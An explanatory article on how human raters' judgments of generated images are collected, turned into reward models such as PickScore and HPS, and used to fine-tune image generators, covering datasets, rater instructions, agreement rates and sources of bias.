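# Human Feedback in Training Image Generators: How Raters' Judgments Shape the Model

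## What is human feedback on images, and where does it enter training?

Human feedback on images consists of people's judgments about pictures, most of them computer-generated. Developers use these judgments to train, steer or rank image generators, which are models that turn a written prompt into a picture or edit a picture that a user supplies. Raters are the people who make the judgments, whether paid or unpaid. They may choose the better of two images, give a score out of ten or mark a defect. The developer is the organisation that trains the generator, and it also decides who rates, what instructions they follow and how to use their ratings.

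Most feedback of this kind comes late in training. A generator first learns from an enormous collection of captioned images, with no rater looking at what it produces. The result is called the base model. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, chosen signal.

### From noise to a picture

Most current generators work by removing noise. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on an open-weight generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a common version of the method. The training software mixes a picture with random noise, in a proportion of t picture to 1 − t noise. The network receives the mixture, the picture's caption and t, and estimates the clean picture minus the noise. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of that estimate across the whole collection of captioned pictures. To make a new picture, the software starts from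 pure noise and a user's prompt, runs the network to get a direction, changes the image slightly in that direction, and repeats until the noise is gone. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

This procedure takes no account of what people like. Two pictures may both match a real user's prompt, "A panda bear as a mad scientist", even though one is crisp and well lit and the other is murky and badly framed. The training error measures only how well the network recovers the pictures in the collection, including plenty of murky ones. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) explains that the usual objective approximates likelihood, which is roughly how probable the model makes its training data, and that image quality often got worse when researchers pursued likelihood more strictly. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and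 colleagues) adds that the training data are noisy and differ from the prompts that users write.

Users can compensate a little by adding words like "award-winning" to a prompt, but this works only for qualities that captions mention. Black and colleagues give the example of file size, which users cannot request through a prompt because captions rarely state it.

FID, a standard metric, measures how closely a batch of generated images resembles a batch of real photographs. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) had people rank the output of nine generator configurations on 100 ordinary photo captions. The FID ranking was almost the opposite of theirs, with a correlation of −0.900. The researchers suspect this is due to a setting that, when turned up, makes images more vivid and less like ordinary photographs. Xu and colleagues compared six generators and found almost no correlation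 between FID and people's preferences (0.09), although they computed FID on different prompts from the ones people judged. Both tests are small, but they make it hard to treat resemblance to photographs as a stand-in for preference.

### One rating, from click to changed model

The Pick-a-Pic project collects people's judgments of images through a website. A visitor types a prompt, sees two images, and clicks the better one or declares a tie. The site then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the visitor keeps choosing until they change the prompt. The project's dataset stores each judgment in a row with the prompt and both images. A row with a winner is a preference pair. When Kirstain and colleagues wrote their paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 judgments on 66,798 prompts.

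The researchers then built a reward model, which gives an image and its prompt a single score. They started from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text and an image match, and trained it further so that it tended to give the image people had picked the higher score. This took less than an hour on eight processors. On 500 held-out examples, the resulting model, PickScore, matched the user's verdict 70.5 per cent of the time, counting half credit when only one of them called a tie. Guessing would score 56.8 per cent. PickScore can now score a million new images without a person looking at any of them.

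The last step is to train the generator. In outline, the generator makes several images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make images like the high-scoring ones more likely. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, a recent open-weight generator, this way in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. PickScore was one of the two preference-based reward models they tried, so clicks from 2023 helped set the weights in an experimental copy of a much newer model. Each click has little effect on its own, and the generator learns what hundreds of thousands of them have in common.

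### Four places where feedback acts

Human feedback first enters when training images are chosen, before a base model exists. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes a small model that predicts people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Schuhmann founded LAION, a non-profit that publishes very large open image datasets. LAION ran the predictor over 2.37 billion web images with English captions, and the 600 million that scored 5 or higher became training data for the first version of Stable Diffusion, an open generator that a lot of later research builds on. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, count 428,632 images in the predictor's own training data, so it scored more than 5,000 unrated images for each rated image it had learned from. A base model may therefore already reflect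 raters' judgments, and comparing a generator before and after fine-tuning will miss them.

When people speak of human feedback, they usually mean its use in fine-tuning. The developers of Qwen-Image fine-tuned it in three steps. They first trained it on images selected to be "clear, rich in detail, bright, and photorealistic". Next, annotators picked the best and worst of several images for the same prompt, and the generator trained on those pairs without a reward model. Finally, the developers ran a smaller round of training against a reward model. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), on a generator from the company Meituan, describes a variant in which an annotation team scores six images per prompt from 1 to 5. The developer discards the 3s and pairs images that scored 4 or 5 with images that scored 1 or 2.

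Feedback can also act after the generator has produced its images, without changing its weights. A reward model scores many images, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying both the starting noise and the wording, and used PickScore to select the best. Evaluators preferred the selected image to an ordinary single image 71.4 per cent of the time. The drawback is the computation wasted on the 99 discarded images. Xu and colleagues, who tried the same method with 64 images, give this as their reason for training the generator instead. A related technique repeatedly adjusts the starting noise of a single image to raise its score. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique to study what reward models score highly.

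Public leaderboards also collect human feedback. On the best known, LMArena (now called Arena), a user types a prompt, two models each produce an image, and the user picks one. The site converts the picks into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. These ratings can influence training as well as measure models. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) points out that organisations often rely on such rankings to show that their models are the state of the art, which gives them a reason to train for whatever voters pick.

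The votes can also be used more directly in training. Ban and colleagues, most of whom work at Arena's company, trained a reward model on about 5 million leaderboard votes from April 2025 to June 2026. They combined it with automated checks by an AI judge, a model that stands in for a human rater, and retrained FLUX.2-dev. Its Arena rating rose from about 1133 to 1202. This is a real gain with Arena's voters, but the votes used to train the reward model and to measure the result came from the same website, so we can't tell from the rating how the images would fare with anyone else.

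### Who the raters are

Some raters are contractors who work for an annotation company under a project's rules. Xu and colleagues recruited theirs this way, as described in the appendix to *ImageReward* (2023). Candidates studied the instructions and took a test that measured their agreement with the researchers and with the other annotators. Those with low agreement were rejected. Inspectors double-checked each annotation. Of the final group, 95.8 per cent had at least a college-level education. Screening like this makes ratings more consistent, partly by choosing people who already judge the way the researchers do.

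Crowdworkers do small paid tasks, typically through an online platform, with less training and less contact. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used labellers whom Kirstain and colleagues describe as crowd workers. The boundary between crowdworkers and experts is loose, since Kirstain and colleagues also describe the *ImageReward* annotators as crowd workers, while Xu and colleagues call them experts.

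Volunteers did much of the early work. Taylor and colleagues traced the three datasets behind the LAION predictor and found that 294 AI enthusiasts had rated one of them. The 50 most active gave 87.4 per cent of those ratings. Another dataset came from 18 people. The largest contained photographs and votes from dpchallenge.com, an English-language photo contest site. Its members voted years before anyone trained an image generator on the results, and they had not consented to this use.

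Ordinary users are the remaining group, and Pick-a-Pic and Arena both depend on them. Their one advantage over other raters is that they wrote the prompt and know what they wanted. When Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict the users' choices, they scored 68.0 per cent, not much better than the 56.8 per cent that guessing scores on the same measure. A contractor who judges a stranger's prompt also doesn't know what the user wanted, and has to rely on personal taste or the developer's instructions.

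### From experiment to routine

The practice is only a few years old. Researchers took the method from language models, where reward models trained on human comparisons were already in use. LAION's predictor of August 2022 was an early application to images, as a filter. In February 2023 Lee and colleagues applied the full method to Stable Diffusion. Labellers marked about 27,000 images as good or bad matches to simple prompts such as "two green dogs on the table", and a reward model learned to predict the marks. The generator fine-tuned with it got colours, counts and backgrounds right more often, though image quality fell slightly. *ImageReward*, with 136,892 comparisons, Pick-a-Pic and the reinforcement-learning method of Black and colleagues all followed by the end of May. By 2025 the Qwen-Image and LongCat-Image reports were describing rating as one production stage among others. In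 August 2026 Mannering and colleagues reviewed the documentation of all 18 open-weight models on LMArena's text-to-image leaderboard. They found that 10 had received some form of preference alignment after their initial training, 3 had not, and 5 gave too little information to tell. The ten belong to only seven model families, but the count leaves out any earlier filtering of training images. It also excludes closed commercial models.

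### Source, carrier or neither

A fine-tuned generator can be skewed towards certain faces or styles, for example, and sometimes the raters are the source. This skew is called rater-driven bias when it begins in the raters' own judgment, so that they lean one way even with a fair choice of images and neutral instructions. Kirstain and colleagues allow for it in their own data, saying that users' preferences "may include biases".

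In other cases raters pass on a skew that already existed. If every picture of a doctor that the generator produces shows a man, the dataset will record a man as the winner whatever the rater thinks about doctors. Instructions can have the same effect. An annotator who follows the Qwen-Image requirement and selects a bright photograph over a dim painting has recorded the developer's taste.

Bias in a scoring model may also arise without raters. Taylor and colleagues report that Schuhmann settled on the LAION predictor's design by looking at the results, and weighted its three datasets equally because that suited his "subjective taste". Abdel Magid and colleagues find demographic skews in CLIP, which was not trained on raters' choices. They list raters' preferences as one place where bias may enter a reward model, along with the generator that made the images, the prompts and the design of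 the reward model itself.

Telling these cases apart requires comparisons. If two groups of raters see the same images under the same instructions and choose differently, the difference comes from the raters. If similar raters choose differently when the wording changes, the instructions account for some of the difference. A skew that also appears in a scorer trained without rating data has at least one source outside the ratings. Often a skew will have several sources. For instance, the photo-contest votes used for the LAION predictor included the full spread of scores for each picture, which showed where voters disagreed, but Schuhmann trained the predictor on the averages. Its scores therefore reflect both the voters' taste and his decision to reduce their disagreement to a single number.

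## What are raters asked to judge, mark or correct?

Suppose a user asks a generator for "a portrait of a baker holding a sign that reads FRESH BREAD" and gets two pictures. One has warm light and a good composition, but the baker's hand has six fingers and the sign reads "FRESH BRAED". The other has a normal hand and a correctly spelt sign, but looks flat and dull. How much a developer can learn from a rater about them depends on the form of the rater's answer and on what the rater is instructed to consider.

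### Choosing and ranking

The simplest format is a choice between two images. If a rater prefers the warmer of two portraits, the dataset records the prompt, both images and which one won. It doesn't show whether the rater missed a sixth finger in the winning portrait or saw it and didn't mind, how close the choice was, or whether both images were poor. The last omission is a large one. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who inspected images from the preference dataset Pick-a-Pic found only about 10 per cent free of visible faults, so most of the winning images probably had faults too.

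Letting raters declare a tie helps a little. Kirstain and colleagues piloted three layouts: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The last gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged. In PickScore's training, a tie counts as half a win for each image.

Ranking produces more comparisons per sitting, since putting four images in order gives six pairs and nine images give 36. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, obtained 645,090 comparisons this way from 107,515 groups of four. If two more baker portraits each had just one of the faults, a ranking would also show which fault the rater minded more. However, the six pairs are not independent judgments, since one lapse of attention can spoil several of them. A ranking also can't record a circular preference, where someone prefers the first image to the second,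 the second to the third, and the third to the first.

### Scoring separate qualities

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, had raters score both images in a pair from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt, and overall quality. The warm portrait might get 5 for aesthetics and 2 for detail, because the definition of detail covers distortion in "the face, hands, and limbs". Two careful raters could mark down the sign under different headings, because misspelt lettering is both a mismatch with the prompt and a badly drawn object, and the definitions don't mention lettering.

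After the raters finished, the researchers converted each pair of scores into a win, a loss or a tie for each quality, so a 5 against a 1 counts the same as a 4 against a 3.

Separate scores show how much a single choice leaves out. On the data of Zhang and colleagues, PickScore scored the image with better aesthetics higher 71.0 per cent of the time, but the image with better detail only 56.7 per cent of the time, where chance would give about 50. Liang and colleagues found that PickScore had a correlation of 0.01 with their raters' scores for plausibility, meaning freedom from malformed or nonsensical content, and 0.35 with their scores for match to the prompt. Their test is a little unfair to PickScore, which was trained to compare images made for the same prompt and here had to score images across different prompts. But Zhang and colleagues compared images made for the same prompt, and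 the result for detail was nearly as bad. When they trained a model on the detail scores alone, using the same version of CLIP that PickScore started from, it reached 76.8 per cent. This suggests that much of the information PickScore lacked was absent from the choices it was trained on.

Checkboxes are a cruder way to separate qualities. Raters for *ImageReward* gave each image three scores from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for problems such as blur, violent content or abnormal body parts. The box for body parts covered six-fingered hands, but no box covered misspelt signs. On average, 21.14 per cent of images had body problems and 3.16 per cent had repeated objects, the next most common problem. But the researchers trained their reward model on the rankings that raters made afterwards, so it could learn about bad hands only from how much lower raters ranked the images that had them.

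### Marking the fault

Liang and colleagues built RichHF-18K, the dataset whose annotations most resemble an editor's marked-up proof. A rater first clicks on every spot where the picture looks wrong, using one kind of point for implausible content and another for a mismatch with the prompt. Software widens each point into a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. The rater then clicks the words in the prompt that the picture doesn't match, and finally gives four scores from 1 to 5. On the warm portrait, a rater would mark the hand and the lettering, since the guidelines list extra body parts and misspelt text as faults unless the prompt calls for them. The rater might also click "BREAD" in the prompt.

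Three people rate each image. The researchers average the scores, and they average the discs into a map that is brightest where all three raters marked a fault. They count a word as wrong if most of the raters clicked it. Rating 18,000 images took about 3,000 hours, or a little over three minutes per image for each rater.

Marks work badly for things missing from the picture. If the generator had left out the sign, the rater would have nowhere to click in the image and could only click the word "sign". Liang and colleagues say that how to label such cases is somewhat ambiguous, and they suspect this makes the mismatch marks noisier. A model trained to predict the clicked words found only about a third of them.

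Liang and colleagues found that their raters marked faces and hands more than the researchers thought necessary. They suggest that faces and hands really were worse than the rest of these pictures, and that people naturally look at them more. The researchers gave the raters frequent feedback to make them "less nitpicking". The final marks therefore reflect both the raters' habit and the researchers' attempt to restrain it, and nobody can separate the two using the published averages.

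### Comparing edits and supplying corrections

Now suppose the baker is a real person who uploads a photograph and asks a generator to fix the spelling on the sign. A rater comparing two edits also needs to see the original. One edit might correct the spelling but slim the baker's face, while the other leaves the face alone but gets a letter wrong. If the rater only clicks on the better edit, that click combines two judgments, whether the generator made the requested change and whether it left everything else as it was. Scoring each one separately would distinguish them. The second judgment doesn't arise with images made from text, because there is no original to preserve.

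The six public datasets compared below contain no edits of this kind. Mannering and colleagues mention another dataset, F-Bench, with preferences about AI-generated and edited faces, but it was not public when they wrote.

A corrected image would give a developer the most information. If someone repaints the baker's hand with five fingers, fixes the lettering and leaves the rest of the warmly lit portrait untouched, the two versions differ only in the faults. If they become a preference pair, the warm light can't be the reason one of them won. The corrected version can also serve as a training image, because it shows what should have been there. But correcting an image takes skill and time, and the new hand is one person's idea of a baker's hand, with a particular age and skin.

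None of the six datasets contains corrections made by people. Liang and colleagues tested an automatic substitute. Their model learned from raters to predict where a person would mark faults, such as a badly drawn hand. A generator called Muse then redraws that area several times, and the software keeps the version with the highest predicted plausibility.

### What the instructions tell raters to value

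Mannering and colleagues report that Pick-a-Pic users saw the instruction "Click the image you personally prefer." This allowed a user to choose a portrait for its warmth even if it showed a hand with six fingers.

Raters for *ImageReward* followed long written instructions to judge images on match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. Fidelity means that things have their proper form. For example, Spider-Man has two legs, and a unicorn has one horn. Harmful images include pornographic, violent or prejudiced ones, and any that cause psychological discomfort. Where the criteria conflict, fidelity and harmlessness usually come before match to the prompt. Under these rules, a rater should rank the dull portrait first, because it has the sound hand and the right words, and the warm one second, even if they would rather have the warm one on the wall.

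Judging fidelity differs from stating a personal preference, but the *ImageReward* document defines fidelity partly by taste. The top fidelity score is for pictures without errors that are also "beautiful and coordinated". For borderline cases, the document tells raters to consider which image they would prefer to receive from an "AI painter".

Wu and colleagues' instructions for version 2 of their Human Preference Dataset (HPD v2) fall between the two. Raters ranked images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", put appearance and image quality ahead of the prompt, and turned to the prompt when they couldn't otherwise decide. In one worked example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", a well-drawn cat with elf ears and no horns ranks above a blurry, badly structured one. By that standard, the misspelt sign hardly matters, and the hand's extra finger matters only if the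 rater considers it severe distortion. The basic rules don't mention harm.

So the same person could rank the warm portrait first for Pick-a-Pic and second for *ImageReward* without any change in taste. Mannering and colleagues have measured how much this kind of wording changes the appeal of attractive faces. That result belongs with the remedies for bias.

Raters may also judge images against a prompt that differs from the user's. Both *ImageReward* and HPD v2 machine-translated English prompts, and raters searched the web for names they didn't know. Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT strip style words from users' prompts, which cut the average length from 25.9 words to 16.7. One user had asked for a Star Wars portrait of Robert Redford, but the cleaned prompt doesn't mention him. The images came from the cleaned prompts, so the comparison was fair to the generators, but raters could not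 judge whether the images matched what users originally wanted.

Instructions have since become more elaborate. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes a document that covers match to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, with five score levels for each and 15 example images per level, for a total of 300. The team kept adding difficult cases and replacing weak examples during rating, so two raters could have worked from different versions of the document.

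### Size, raters and agreement

*HPSv3* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds the newest of the six datasets, HPD v3, by adding images from newer generators and good photographs to HPD v2. Its raters considered aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, with no fixed standard for weighing them. MHP, in the table, is the dataset by Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | What raters did | Size | Raters | Reported agreement |
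|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues | Clicked the image they personally preferred, or a tie | 968,965 judgments | 6,394 unpaid web users | None between users; outsiders predicted users' choices with 68.0% accuracy |
| ImageRewardDB, *ImageReward* | Scored images, ticked problems, then ranked 4 to 9 images | 136,892 pairs | Annotation company staff, with one rater per prompt and inspectors | 65.3% between annotators |
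| HPD v2, Wu and colleagues | Ranked 4 images (9 or 10 in the test set), mainly by appeal | 798,090 choices | 50 contractors and 7 checkers | 78.1% for a single person |
| RichHF-18K, Liang and colleagues | Marked regions and words, gave four scores | 18,000 images | 27 trained annotators, three per image | Same score from all three on about 25% of images, within one point on about 85% |
| MHP, Zhang and colleagues | Scored both images in a pair on four qualities | 918,315 pairs | 170 crowdsourced annotators and 28 inspectors, three annotators per pair | None |
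| HPD v3, Ma and colleagues | Chose one of two images | 1.17 million comparisons | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus choices by Midjourney users | 76.5% average "convergence" |

The figures in the last column measure different things, and none is corrected for chance agreement. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time. If we ignore ties, the 65.3 per cent for *ImageReward* is therefore about 31 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Even the researchers, who wrote the rules, agreed with one another only 71.2 per cent of the time.

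For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues report 78.1 per cent accuracy for a single person, while Ma and colleagues report an average convergence of 59.9 per cent. Such figures depend on the images being compared as well as on the measure. The HPD v2 test set mixes output from nine generators of very uneven quality with some real photographs, so many of its comparisons are easy. The *ImageReward* test set contains only Stable Diffusion images, which are harder to tell apart.

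Agreement also rises when a developer selects for it. Annotators for HPD v3 had to give the expected answer, set by 20 professional artists, on at least 16 of 20 image pairs. Ma and colleagues then trained their reward model only on annotated pairs where confidence between annotators exceeded 95 per cent. Zhang and colleagues disqualified people who strayed too far from the majority, which reduced their pool from 210 to 198. These steps remove careless work, but they also remove pictures on which tastes differ and people with unusual taste. A high agreement rate doesn't show how much of the discarded work was careless and how much reflected differences in taste.

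Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user IDs, so researchers can group one person's choices and compare them with another's. Wu and colleagues left out all information about annotators for privacy, and each group of images in their training set has only one rater, so nobody outside the project could find out whether two of the 50 contractors had opposite tastes.

### Old datasets in current work

Four of the six datasets date from 2023, and their images came from generators that developers have long since replaced. Pick-a-Pic's images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, early variants of Stable Diffusion XL and a model called Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Researchers still use the judgments. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) takes the 631 people with the most preference pairs in Pick-a-Pic's first version, holds back 50 pairs from each, and tries to predict those choices from the same person's other pairs.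 *FestDPO* (2026) covers training generators that need only a few steps. It uses the 500 test prompts from Pick-a-Pic's second version, which has 851,293 pairs, and also draws on HPD v2.

Researchers now use the other datasets mainly through the reward models trained on them. In 2026 Mannering and colleagues audited reward models based on ImageRewardDB, Pick-a-Pic, MHP, HPD v2 and HPD v3, and described such models as widely used to guide, fine-tune and evaluate generators.

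### Does finer feedback train a better reward model?

A click hides much of a rater's judgment, so developers could ask for more detail. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a study presented at the AI ethics conference AIES, tested this approach and found that it helps only under some conditions.

In one study, researchers used about 5,000 generated images. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would serve a purpose, such as a phone background or a T-shirt, and the researchers averaged the ratings into an overall score. One reward model learned to predict that score directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted, bright or funny and whether it showed the right objects, and then combined them into an overall score. The direct model did better on images that the models had not seen. It was also cheaper,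 assuming every label costs the same.

This result is weaker evidence against detailed human feedback than it seems, because the detailed labels did not come from people. An AI model, PaLI, supplied the image-quality labels, and another automated system checked whether the images matched the prompt. Collins and colleagues suggest that the detailed reward models may have lost because the automatic labels were wrong, because a simple weighted sum was a poor way to combine them, or because the labels did not cover the attributes that mattered. They also had people compare images that the two kinds of reward model favoured, and the direct model's advantage disappeared. Its choice received 25.6 per cent of votes, the detailed model's received 24.9 per cent, and the rest were "unsure".

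In a second experiment, the researchers replaced human preference with an artificial rule, so that they knew exactly what made an image good. The rule checked whether an image was photorealistic, then whether it was visually compelling, then whether it was chaotic. This time, the reward model trained on those three attributes beat the one trained on the overall verdict. Adding more attributes helped little, and a model trained only on irrelevant attributes did far worse. The three-attribute model's advantage was partly built into the experiment, since the same automatic labels defined the rule and trained the model. Still, the experiment shows that the choice of questions can decide the outcome.

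Detailed questions also take up raters' time, and some get almost no useful answers. Raters took an average of 56.1 seconds to say which of two images was more distorted, and 52.7 seconds to say which they preferred overall. The question about which was funnier took only 12.8 seconds, but 98.6 per cent of the answers were "unsure".

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on all four kinds of score in their human-labelled dataset, and it correctly predicted overall preference 74.2 per cent of the time. The same design trained on overall scores alone managed 73.5 per cent, so the three extra questions added less than one percentage point. The gain was larger for detail, where the combined model reached 85.2 per cent and reward models trained on a single overall preference scored between about 57 and 62. The extra questions are therefore of little use to a developer who only wants to know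 which picture people will pick, but they can help one who wants to fix specific details, such as hands.

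## How do ratings become a score that a computer can apply?

A reward model has to score pictures that no rater has seen. Ratings on a scale make this fairly simple, since a model can learn to output the average rating, as the LAION predictor does. Most reward models instead learn from comparisons, such as a rater's choice between two portraits of a baker, which record the preferred picture but don't give either one a score.

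### From choices to a score gap

The standard solution is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each image a positive strength, a for image A and b for image B, and suppose that A wins with probability a / (a + b). An image three times as strong as its rival then wins three times in four. Now define an image's score, s, as the natural logarithm of its strength, so that a = e^s(A) and b = e^s(B). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^s(A) gives:

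P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to the score of every image made for a prompt changes none of the probabilities. A score of 7 therefore means nothing on its own, and comparisons within prompts don't show how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another.

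Training then looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In slightly simplified notation it is:

Loss(φ) = −E[ ln σ( s(W, c) − s(L, c) ) ]

Here c is the prompt, W is the image the rater chose, and L is the one the rater rejected. The score s depends on φ, the reward model's weights, which training adjusts. The σ term is the probability the reward model assigns to the rater's choice. Taking its logarithm, ln, penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.30 for 0.1. E means the average over all preference pairs, and the minus sign makes the loss positive.

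Suppose 100 raters compare the same two portraits, A and B, and 55 choose A. If d is the score gap (A's score minus B's), the total loss is −55 ln σ(d) − 45 ln(1 − σ(d)), which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.55. The fitted gap is therefore ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The gap is about 0.85 if 70 raters choose A and 2.20 if 90 do. If all 100 do, there is no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

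Unanimity is common because many pairs, including those in HPD v2's training set, have only one vote. Fitting any one of these pairs alone would push the gap between the two images' scores towards infinity. The scores stay finite because the same weights also have to fit hundreds of thousands of other pairs, including similar ones where the vote went the other way. A reward model with too many trainable weights can memorise the votes. *ImageReward* reports that its model quickly overfitted in this way, and that the researchers got their best results by freezing 70 per cent of the layers in the model they started from.

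The formula gives each image its own score, but Su and colleagues note that it assumes preferences depend on the quality of each image and not on how the two interact. If A beats B 55 times in 100, and B beats C 55 times in 100, the formula requires A to beat C about 60 times in 100. Real raters may not behave like this. They can even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, for instance if light decides one comparison and lettering another. Neither single scores nor a ranking can represent such circular preferences.

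### How accompanying features earn score

The loss contains no information about why an image won, so any feature that helps predict the winner can raise an image's score, including one that raters ignored.

For example, suppose that in every pair of portraits one baker has a normal hand and the other has a hand with six fingers, and raters choose the normal hand 90 times in 100, whatever the lighting. One portrait in each pair also has warm light. In 70 pairs out of 100, this is the portrait with the normal hand, perhaps because a better generator produced both features. Raters therefore choose the warm portrait 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent of the time. A reward model that can detect warm light but can't count fingers will give warm light a score advantage of ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66, although no rater chose on that basis. A model that can detect both will give the normal hand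 an advantage of 2.20 and warm light no advantage.

How much a reward model rewards the wrong feature therefore depends partly on what it can detect in a picture. Su and colleagues tested this by scoring the same image with two captions, one right and one wrong, so that the picture's attractiveness couldn't affect the result. Chance is 50 per cent. PickScore gave the right caption the higher score 51.7 per cent of the time in a test of spatial relations and 52.8 per cent in a test of counting. For HPS v2, the reward model trained on HPD v2, the figures were 48.9 and 56.2 per cent. Both models did much better on easier tests. When the wrong caption merely added something that wasn't in the picture, PickScore was right 81.6 per cent of the time. But a model that counts this badly probably uses other features to tell a good hand from a bad one.

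The researchers also split the score into two parts. The first is the image's average score over many different prompts, which reflects qualities such as sharpness and polish. The second is the remainder, which depends on how well the image fits the particular prompt. The images in an ordinary preference pair can differ in both parts, so training can reduce the loss through either one. In a pair made of one image and two captions, the first part is the same on both sides and cancels out.

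Su and colleagues trained a reward model on about three-quarters ordinary pairs from ImageRewardDB and one-quarter caption pairs. It averaged 85.3 per cent on the visual tests, while the same design trained without the caption pairs averaged 78.4. Yet both models predicted human choices with 66.3 per cent accuracy. Two reward models can therefore predict raters' choices equally well while responding to different things in the image.

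Ban and colleagues took a simpler precaution with the reward model they trained on Arena votes. They randomly altered the brightness, contrast and colour of the training images by a few per cent and added faint noise, which made those properties less useful for predicting votes. This can't prevent the model from favouring warm light across a whole scene or an attractive face, because those features survive such small changes.

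### What the starting model contributes

Developers usually start a reward model from a model that has already learned to connect pictures with text. PickScore starts from CLIP, which has one network that turns a text into a list of numbers and another that turns an image into a list of the same length. CLIP learned from captioned images to give matching texts and images similar lists. To get a score, PickScore multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and multiplies the total by a learned constant. Training on raters' choices adjusts both networks.

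*ImageReward* starts from BLIP, which combines features of the text and the image inside the network. A small added network converts the combined features into a score. *ImageReward* reports that the BLIP version predicted 65.1 per cent of raters' choices, while a CLIP version trained on the same number of prompts predicted 63.0 per cent. Newer reward models often start from vision-language models, which are large language models that also accept images. HPSv3, which Ma and colleagues trained on HPD v3, starts from one with 7 billion weights, and the Arena reward model starts from one with 27 billion.

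Raters' choices therefore modify a model that already contains many associations the raters did not supply. The choices provide direct evidence about an association only when the images in a pair differ in the relevant way. If nearly every pair of baker portraits shows two men, the votes provide almost no information about how to score a portrait of a woman baker, and the score will depend largely on what the starting model learned from captions.

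The best direct evidence that such associations survive comes from text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models for language, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. When one developer had used the same preference data on both, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models before any reward training, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical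 data and settings.

Image reward models are built similarly, so they probably inherit associations too, but we can't tell from the language experiment which ones or how strongly. Ma and colleagues compared starting models for images, but they measured accuracy, not values. With the same training data, a model built on CLIP predicted 63.5 per cent of choices in the HPD v3 test, and one built on the 7-billion-weight vision-language model predicted 76.9 per cent.

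Training on preferences can also damage a model's existing abilities. Su and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on ImageRewardDB alone. Its accuracy at predicting human choices rose from 55.3 to 66.3 per cent, but its average on the visual tests fell from 85.4 to 78.4. They report a larger fall of 12.9 points for HPSv3, but this is weaker evidence because they compared it with Qwen2.5-VL, while Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL as their starting model.

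### From HPS to HPSv3

One of the first reward models for generated images used choices that people had made for their own purposes. In *Human Preference Score*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected messages from a Discord channel where a bot made several images for each prompt. Users sent their favourite back to the bot for refinement, and the researchers treated this as a vote. They gathered 25,205 choices from 2,659 users and used most of them to fine-tune CLIP. The resulting model, HPS, picked the user's favourite from up to four images 43.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for people asked to guess and 26.1 per cent for chance.

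PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2 followed the same year, using more data, mostly pairwise comparisons. The table compares their accuracy on held-out choices with people's accuracy on the same items.

| Reward model | Starting model | Test | Accuracy | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS, Wu and colleagues | CLIP | One choice from up to four images | 43.5% | 42.0% | 26.1% |
| PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues | CLIP | Pick-a-Pic, with half credit for some ties | 70.5% | 68.0% | 56.8% |
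| *ImageReward* | BLIP | 778 pairs, agreement with annotators | 65.3% | 65.3% | 50% |
| HPS v2, Wu and colleagues | CLIP | HPD v2 | 83.3% | 78.1% | 50% |
| HPSv3, Ma and colleagues | Qwen2-VL | HPD v2 | 85.4% | 78.1% | 50% |

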